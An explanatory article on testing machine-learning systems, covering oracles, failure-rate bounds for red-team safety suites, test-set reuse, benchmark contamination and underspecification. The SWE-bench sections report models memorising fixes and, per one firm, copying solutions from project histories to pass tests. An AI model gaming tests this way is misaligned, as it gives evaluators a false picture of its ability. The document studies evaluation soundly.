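# Testing machine-learning systems beyond fixed test sets

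## How testing a learned system differs from testing a program

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs against what the program should do. Machine-learning testing does the same for learned systems, such as image classifiers, driving controllers and language models, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data (parameters) rather than rules a programmer wrote. The field is young; of the 144 papers on it that Zhang, Harman and colleagues counted in *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), 85% had been published since 2016.

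The basic terms come from ordinary software testing. A test case is one input on which the tester runs the system once. An oracle is whatever determines whether the output is correct, which may be a label, a rule, a person or another program. A failure is an input on which the system gives an unacceptable output. Testers use the same terms for learned systems, but some are much harder to apply there.

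### Written rules and fitted numbers

A function that reads a date and returns the day of the week normally has three parts: a check that the date exists, the calendar arithmetic, and an error message for dates such as 31 February. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) describes programmed components in general as having this structure. In the paper, the specification is a function S that assigns every input either a correct output or an error. The tester picks inputs t and checks that the component's output C(t) equals S(t). The tester can also see which lines of code the tests have run. If no test has reached the error message, more testing is needed.

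A trained image classifier offers much less to hold on to. Nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a cat, so a set of labelled examples stands in for the specification. The developers choose a network of simple computing units (neurons), and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs match the examples closely enough. What Dola and colleagues ask of the finished network N is

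Pr( N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where V is the set of valid inputs, those that belong to the task, and ε is the error rate the developers will put up with. S still appears in the formula, though nobody may ever have written it out. And the requirement is a probability. A calendar function that gets one date wrong has a bug. A classifier that gets one picture in a hundred wrong may be doing exactly what its developers asked for.

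A learned system's behaviour depends on its parameters, so the code reveals little about it. An image classifier, for example, applies the same multiplications and additions to every picture, so the first test runs nearly every line, and line coverage does not measure how thoroughly the system has been tested. Retraining can also change the behaviour without any change to the code, even if the data is the same and only the random seed differs. A test result therefore applies only to the parameters tested.

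A program can reject invalid input with an error message, but a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes has no such output, so it will assign even a photograph of a shoe to one of the ten. Developers can train a network to flag such inputs, but Dola and colleagues note that this is uncommon, and that valid and invalid inputs activate many of the same neurons. So when a test generator produces a smudge and the network labels it a 7, someone has to decide whether the smudge was a valid test input.

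### Failures and faults

Programmers usually test to find faults, the shared causes of failures. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) argued in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that the concept of a fault is not well defined even for ordinary programs. People identify a fault by the change that removed it, but countless other changes would have removed the same failures, and two teams debugging the same program may produce different lists of faults. They preferred the term "failure region", meaning the exact set of failing inputs that some change to the program corrects without causing new failures.

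A neural network has no faulty line of code to change, so developers usually retrain it, which may also change its outputs on other inputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) approximates faults by grouping misclassified inputs that share characteristics and counting each group as one fault. This count is rough because similar inputs may fail for different reasons, but counting each failure separately is worse. *CAFD* (2026) points out that a single fault can cause many failures, so two test sets with equal numbers of failures may expose very different numbers of faults. For example, 500 misread digits may all result from one weakness, such as trouble recognizing sevens with a crossbar.

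### The oracle problem

A tester can check the calendar function against a calendar, which serves as the oracle. Many learned systems have no oracle, and testers call this the oracle problem. It is partly unavoidable, because people train these systems to answer questions whose answers they do not already have. According to Zhang and colleagues, testers usually pay people to label data by hand, which is slow and expensive and so limits how many tests they can run.

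Testers can sometimes find errors without knowing the correct answer. In differential testing, they give one input to several systems built for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error, though this misses any error that all the systems share. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) reviews this method among others. Testers can also use metamorphic relations, which are rules that link the outputs for two related inputs. Every oracle still needs some source for its judgments about correctness. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) sorts oracles built with language models by that source, which can include specifications, existing code, earlier versions of the software, people, and the language model itself.

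An oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct, can itself be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers long used to measure coding ability. Its oracle is a collection of automated tests that a proposed fix must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. The audit deliberately chose hard problems, so the 59.4% rate does not carry over to the other 362. Still, a good part of the models' apparent failures came from flaws in the oracle.

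Often the oracle is now a language model that grades another model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting error. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The share of all answers that the judge accepts is then

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

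*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a language model judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. With this judge, a system that is right 50% of the time will score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 84%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two systems from 40 percentage points to 24. Testers who know both error rates can calculate a system's true accuracy from its score, and they can estimate those rates from a sample of answers graded by people.

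### Accuracy depends on the mix of inputs

The standard test of a learned system uses a held-out test set, a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to estimate accuracy. Zhang and colleagues define correctness as the probability that the system's answer matches the true answer on an input drawn from the distribution of future data. Because future data is not available, developers estimate this probability from the system's average accuracy on the test set. An input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs, and it can differ between training, testing and use.

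Consider a system that is 99% accurate on inputs from group A and 70% accurate on inputs from group B. The groups might be photographs taken by day and by night. If the test set is 95% A and 5% B, the system scores

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70% ≈ 97.6%.

Now suppose that the mix in use is 60% A and 40% B. Accuracy in use is

0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 70% = 87.4%.

The system is the same one. Its error rate has gone up about fivefold, from 2.45% to 12.6%, because the mix of inputs moved.

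Reporting the two groups separately would fix this example, but only if somebody thought to separate them. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) also object that averages give every error the same weight. For a driving system, misidentifying a can on the street counts the same as misidentifying a pedestrian. A system with 99% accuracy can therefore still make very serious errors in the remaining 1% of cases.

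A held-out test set also has to stay out of the training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some SWE-bench Verified problems. The models had already seen at least some of the test problems, so their scores partly measure memory.

### What a clean run of tests can establish

Suppose that a tester runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. The failure rate p, the share of inputs from the distribution of use on which the system fails, need not be zero. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run of n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be before a clean run became a one-in-twenty surprise? Set

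(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. With n = 1,000, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. A system at that limit would fail 3,000 times in a million uses.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, pressed the rule on surgeons who reported series of operations without a complication. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety test suites for language models, most of which consist of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench suite, leaves an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 clean tests, and the largest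 of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. The calculation also runs the other way, from a true failure rate to the chance that a model passes every test regardless:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Passing every AdvBench prompt is decent evidence that a model's failure rate is below one in a hundred, but almost no evidence that it is below one in ten thousand.

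All of this assumes independent draws from the distribution of use and an oracle that makes no errors, and real test suites rarely meet either condition. Prompts tend to come in families, often as paraphrases of one template, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the rest. The standard correction divides the number of tests, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 tests carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this correction as only a first approximation.

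A mismatch between the test distribution and the distribution of use can do more damage. At the 95/5 mix of groups A and B, only about 50 of 1,000 tests come from B. Even if a system passes all 1,000, its failure rate on B could still be almost 6%. If B makes up 40% of use, B alone could account for more than 20,000 failures in a million uses. If the tests had left B out, they would have put no limit on its failure rate. An oracle that catches only half of the failures doubles the limit on the overall failure rate, to 0.6%.

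A language model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, even with the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% for a small model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. One safe answer to a prompt doesn't show that the next user who sends it will also get a safe answer.

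### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Drawing test inputs at random from the distribution of use is the right way to estimate a failure rate but a slow way to find rare failures. Frankl and colleagues call this operational testing and contrast it with debug testing, in which the tester deliberately looks for failures. Suppose a program has one failure region, which inputs in use hit with probability q and the debug tester's inputs hit with probability d. The tester runs T tests and removes the region if a test exposes it. The expected failure probability afterwards is q(1 − d)ᵀ for debug testing and q(1 − q)ᵀ for operational testing, so debug testing does better whenever d is greater than q. If q is 0.001 and d is 0.01, 1,000 operational tests will miss the region 37% of the time, while 1,000 debug tests will almost never miss it.

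The comparison is less clear when a program has several failure regions. A debug tester may find many failures that users would almost never encounter, and fixing them would make the program hardly more reliable. Debug testing alone also doesn't measure how often a system fails in use. If 30 out of 100 hand-picked inputs fail, the system might fail constantly in use or hardly ever.

A tester who knows how the selection of inputs differs from the distribution of use can sometimes find many failures and still estimate the failure rate in use. In the first version of the two-group example, with use at the 95/5 mix, 1,000 random draws would turn up about 25 failures. A tester who instead takes 500 inputs from each group will find about 155, and can weight the two groups' failure rates 95 to 5 to get the same overall rate of 2.45%. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) presents DeepEST, a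 more elaborate sampling method that also seeks out failures while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased. In experiments on five pairings of a neural network with a dataset, its estimates were comparable in precision to those of existing sampling methods and often better, and it found 5 to 30 times as many errors with the same number of tests.

No such correction is available when an expert writes each prompt after studying the answer to the last one. Kaur counts a hundred such prompts as a single trial, because each depends on the ones before it, and a second trial requires starting again from scratch.

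### Coverage, robustness and failure discovery

Most of the numbers reported in work on testing learned systems measure coverage, robustness or failure discovery. Coverage is how much of something, such as the lines of a program or the neurons of a network, the tests have exercised. Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving correctly when its input is changed in specified ways, and Zhang and colleagues measure it as the drop in correctness that a change causes. Failure discovery concerns which failures the tests found and, where the sampling allows an estimate, how often they occur.

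It is easy to do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A test suite can activate every neuron in a network and expose no failures. A classifier that labels every picture a cat is as accurate on blurred pictures as on sharp ones, but it is right only about the cats. A search for failures can find a thousand of them on inputs that no user will ever send.

Property-based testing is one of several ways to go beyond a fixed test set. It generates many inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for all of them, for instance that a typo in a film review does not change the predicted rating. This eases the oracle problem because testers can check the rule on unlabelled inputs.

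Distribution-aware testing chooses or weights inputs by how likely they are to appear in training or in use. It reduces the effort spent on inputs that do not belong to the task, but it needs an estimate of the distribution, which can be wrong.

Adaptive testing uses earlier results to choose each new test. It can find failures that random sampling would take millions of attempts to find, but the share of its tests that fail does not measure the system's failure rate.

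## Test sets collected a second time

A model's score on a held-out test set should predict how it will do on new examples of the same kind. Researchers can check this by collecting a second test set in the same way as the first and running the same models on it. A fall in scores has three likely causes. The models may have memorised test items that were in their training data. Developers may have selected models by their test scores, favouring those that happened to suit those particular examples. Or the distribution may have changed, so that the new examples are harder. The first two causes make the old score too high. If the distribution changed, both scores can be right, each for its own mix of inputs, such as photographs taken by day and by night.

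### ImageNet, collected again

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its makers gathered candidate images from services such as Flickr, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select those that matched each label. By 2019 researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years, so they had reason to suspect that choosing classifiers by their test scores had inflated those scores.

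Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection procedure. They searched Flickr for images from about the same period as the originals. Workers saw grids of 48 images with the name and definition of a class, and marked the images they thought belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is the image's selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they drew ten new images with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. These 10,000 images form the new test set, ImageNetV2.

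Every model did worse on the new test set. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, an early and influential neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Typical drops were between 11 and 14 percentage points. With 10,000 images, sampling error is about one point either way, so it cannot explain these drops.

If selection were to blame, the newest models should have suffered most, because they came out of the most rounds of tuning. Part of each gain on the old test would have vanished on the new one. But the models kept almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

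new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. On a similar remake of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the figure was about 1.7. Selecting models by their scores on the old test would have made the gains on the new one smaller, not larger. Recht and colleagues concede that reusing the old test might lower every model's score on the new one by roughly the same amount, which would leave the gains unchanged. Ruling that out would require images from the original collection that somebody had set aside at the start, and they knew of none.

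That left a changed distribution. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

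All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, but the average score varies by 14 points across them, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of the later convolutional networks in the study.

### A bias in the matching

The models lost almost 12 points on the matched set, even though its images were supposed to be as easy as the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the loss to the way the images were matched.

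Ten workers' judgements give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. If eight of the ten say that a new image from Flickr matches its label, it is more likely to be a mediocre image that scored too high by chance than an excellent one that scored too low, because the Flickr pool holds many poor matches. The reverse is true of an original ImageNet image with the same score, because it has already passed one round of filtering. When new and original images are paired by score, the new ones will therefore be harder on average.

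Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads each time. Those fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time when you flip them again.

They also worked out a simple model of the effect. Suppose that true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a standard curve for proportions, and those in ImageNet follow Beta(α + 1, β). If n workers judge each image, the matched set is a mixture in which only a share

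n / (n + α + β)

follows the ImageNet distribution, and the rest follows the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the share is 71%. With 40 workers it rises to 91%, but no finite number of workers gets it to 100%.

The real data fit this account. Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher average selection frequency for the new images (73%) than for the originals (71%). When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the new images averaged lower than the originals, at 80.7% compared with 85.2%. When they redid the matching on the earlier study's data with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as it should if noise is the cause.

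They then reweighted the new images to match the originals in true selection frequency. Reweighting with the raw 40-worker readings cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Modelling the noise left in those readings cut it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. So roughly 8 of the 11.7 points came from harder images that the original matching had let in.

The correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 in their own fit to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. The newer models no longer look better on fresh images than their old scores suggest, but they don't look clearly worse either, so the case against serious overfitting is weaker but still holds. Some of the remaining 3.6 points may come from selection, and some from differences between workers that the statistical model leaves out. Another possible cause is that the original images have now passed two rounds of judging, years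 apart, and the new ones only one.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

Why would anyone expect reuse to do harm? Suppose that a developer tests k models on the same n examples and reports the best score. Some of the models will have been lucky. For a single model, fixed before anyone looks at the test set, the chance that its score exceeds its true accuracy by ε or more is at most e^(−2ε²n). For k such models, the chance that at least one does so is at most k times as large. Setting k·e^(−2ε²n) equal to 1 and solving for ε gives the rough size of the largest lucky gain:

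ε ≈ √(ln k / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points for a million models and 1.9 for a thousand. Because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models, testing many models does little damage if the list was complete before testing began.

In practice developers look at a score, change the model and test again, so the later models depend on the test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much this can inflate scores with an attack on competition leaderboards. The attacker submits random guesses for a set of hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each example. With 10,000 examples, each kept submission is right only about 50.4% of the time, but the vote combines these small advantages. After a thousand random submissions it will score about 57%, and after ten thousand about 71%, while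 its accuracy on new examples is still 50%. With k submissions and n examples, the inflation grows roughly with √(k/n), without the logarithm that slows its growth when the models don't depend on the test set.

Reusing a test set can inflate scores even when nobody cheats. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new examples. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples because the analyst had also used them to choose the attributes.

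Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares its average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the difference is within a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, the analyst gets only the training score and learns almost nothing about the held-out examples. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out score with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting and gave accuracy estimates correct to within its threshold of four points.

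In theory the analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in the size of the held-out set, provided few of them reveal overfitting. This condition is hard to meet with neural networks, because a network that fits its training data almost perfectly will show a gap between its training and held-out scores nearly every time, and each check will use up budget. Dwork and colleagues also ran their experiments with smaller settings than their proof requires.

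Blum and Hardt propose a simpler rule, under which a leaderboard publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best and otherwise repeats the old one. They suggest that researchers who care only about beating the record already more or less follow this rule, which may be one reason ImageNet held up. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer another reason in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two of the 66 ImageNet models they compared were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When chance raises the score of one model, it tends to raise the scores of similar models too, so testing a thousand similar models carries much less risk of overfitting to the test set than testing a thousand unrelated ones.

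### Arithmetic problems and memorised answers

Memorised test items became a prominent concern with language models, because these models train on text from the internet, where many test sets are freely available. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data contamination. An early suspected case was GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

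In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, without help from language models. They kept this new set, GSM1k, private. After the ImageNet episode, there was a concern that the new problems might be harder, so they checked this in several ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People working under time pressure solved slightly more of the new problems than the old. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, which could not have memorised GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is the most useful because it tests for a changed distribution on models where contamination is impossible.

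Some newer models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorization probably doesn't fully explain the drops. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also dropped sharply, and Zhang, Da and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' developers had been optimizing for the benchmark score.

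A model could memorise some answers and still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, dropped 6% on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used an easier method, turning existing GSM8k problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Templates can produce any number of new problems, but they are all variations on the old ones. A lower score is also harder to interpret, because language models of that period did worse with larger numbers even when the problem was otherwise the same. Both tests are now mainly of historical interest, because by June 2024 the top models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8k, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

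### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems with the faulty tests, and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen slowly over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

The faulty tests explain part of the slowdown. The audit found serious flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, whereas Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to that limit. The audit found that some tests required unstated details and others checked for extra work. In one case, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly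 but still failed the tests.

Contamination made this worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that a good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, a change to Django, required a parameter named edit_only that the problem description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models for up to 15 turns. One, Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the problem description and the fix almost word for word, including the line numbers. The probes don't show how much memorization raised scores. Selection may also have raised them, since developers had quoted the benchmark at release after release, but the audit did not test for it.

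A model can also look up the answer during the test. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes each project's later history before a run, because that history contains the fix a person wrote.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, built in much the same way from the records of real software projects. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some of those passes probably involved no cheating, since some tests were so weak that they accepted incomplete fixes, but others did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing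 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI attributes the benchmark's flaws to its source material. Programmers wrote the original problem reports and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, and they often settled the details in long discussions that the benchmark leaves out. The company now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing models.

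## Models trained alike that behave differently

A second test set shows how much a score depends on the particular examples. Researchers can also keep the same examples and train the system again. A number called the random seed determines the network's random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in the seed usually reach almost the same held-out accuracy, so developers tend to treat the models as interchangeable. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that such models can behave very differently on other inputs.

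### Many solutions with the same score

Their simplest example has no neural network in it. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where S is the number of people still susceptible, N is the population, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If infections grow at about 10% a day, β = 0.3 with D = 5 fits the data as well as β = 0.15 with D = 20. But the first pair of values implies a peak with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of about 30%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

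The general definition uses the risk of a predictor f, which is its average error on inputs from the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions. Let F* be the set of predictors that the training pipeline could return and whose risk is close to the lowest attainable. The pipeline is underspecified if F* has many members. This does no harm if they all behave alike in use. If they don't, the pipeline has no basis for preferring the good ones, because it selects by risk and they all have about the same risk. Arbitrary details such as the seed then settle which one comes out.

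### Three kinds of stress test

To tell the members of F* apart, a tester needs inputs on which they differ. A stress test is an evaluation on inputs designed to probe a behaviour that ordinary held-out accuracy does not check. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

- A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature, such as a patient's skin type, and compares accuracy across the groups.
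- A shifted test measures accuracy on a different distribution, such as blurred photographs or images from a camera that supplied no training data.
- A contrastive test changes a single input in a specified way and checks how the output responds. For example, a model that scores how similar two sentences are should find "a doctor is walking" as close to a sentence about a man walking as to one about a woman walking.

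A shifted test gives one average, which can hide a pattern that a contrastive test would expose. Contrastive tests check metamorphic relations, so they often need no labels.

### Changing only the seed

In each experiment, the researchers train the same pipeline several times with different seeds, confirm that the ordinary test scores match, and then run stress tests on every model.

For images, they used ImageNet and two networks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, 50 times. They also made 30 fine-tuned versions of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. Fine-tuning means training a network further on a more specific set of examples. The stress tests included ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as pixelation to the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table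 gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

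The spread in scores between ResNet-50 runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A run's score on ordinary images gave little indication of how well it would do on corrupted ones. The scaled-up BiT model was far more accurate, but its runs still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

The main medical case is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three types of network, on data from a collection covering 703,782 patients. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For the stress test, they shifted the time of day in each patient's record and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Hospitals run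 routine tests in the morning and order extra ones for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test partly reflects how the staff work. Under the stress test, scores fell and varied more between models. Of two models that differed only in their seeds, one reacted far more strongly than the other, and the two models' decisions mostly changed at different points in the patients' records.

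The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten models that detect eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from their training data than on the ordinary test (one-sided p = 0.007), but only 287 images came from that camera. Among ten models that classify skin conditions, the variation looked systematic for one of the four skin types examined (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in nine.

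### Uniform drops and uneven ones

A model can also fail in use because relying on the wrong feature makes it more accurate on its training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case the most accurate predictor on that data had to use the ink. Every model retrained on the same data would share this defect, and the remedy is different data.

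When accuracy falls in some runs but not in others, the data and the architecture evidently allow a better model than the pipeline reliably produces. An extra requirement might then select the better models without lowering ordinary accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary result of this kind, in which a kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on the ordinary test as the original.

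*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tests the same remedy on models that predict ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment. Doctors expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, as the cancer stage increases. Two models trained on the same data broke this rule in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should push the prediction in only one direction, and built the answers into training as constraints. This corrected the behaviour without reducing performance, but constraints help only with requirements that somebody has thought to state.

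Most failures probably have both causes. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 models' scores by 56 points on average, while the standard deviation across runs was only 2.4 points. Most of the loss was therefore common to all the runs, and a different seed would not have prevented it. But changing the seed explores only a small part of F*, and D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate, would reveal more variation.

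### Choosing among models when stress tests disagree

A developer could train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This works for the behaviour the test checks, but it may not improve other behaviours.

D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main ordinary test. The researchers then ran 12 stress tests, some of which added spelling errors or irrelevant phrases. One, HANS, contains pairs of sentences that share many words, though the second may not follow from the first. Accuracy on HANS had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on the ordinary test, and of no more than 0.2 with accuracy on any other stress test. The high correlations, of up to 0.8, were between versions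 of the same test.

If an application has five requirements and performance on each is unrelated to performance on the others, only about one model in 32 will be above the median on all five. The developer has to test each requirement separately and may have to train many models to find one that meets them all. Choosing a model by its stress-test score also inflates that score, as it does with an ordinary test set, so the developer needs fresh stress examples to evaluate the chosen model. Averaging the models' predictions may not solve the problem, because the average includes members of F* that generalize badly.

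### How much of the variation is noise

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, argues that most of the variation between runs on an ordinary test set is harmless. Jordan trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. If some runs had produced better models, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

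Different runs get different borderline images right, much as if each image had its own biased coin. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If the errors are independent, the variance of the test score between runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Any variance beyond what the formula predicts reflects real differences between the models. For CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 points from real differences. Retraining until the test score improves therefore mostly selects for luck.

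This is compatible with underspecification, which requires near-equal performance on the training distribution. On the stress test with pixelated images, however, the spread is too large to be luck. ImageNet-C uses the 50,000 ordinary test images, so with an average accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points.

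Jordan also found that how much the seed matters depends heavily on the stress test. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test, 0.071 on ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues collected, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which has many sketch-like images. The last figure is more than seven times the first, but still only about a quarter of a point. Jordan does not know why the variation appears when the distribution shifts.

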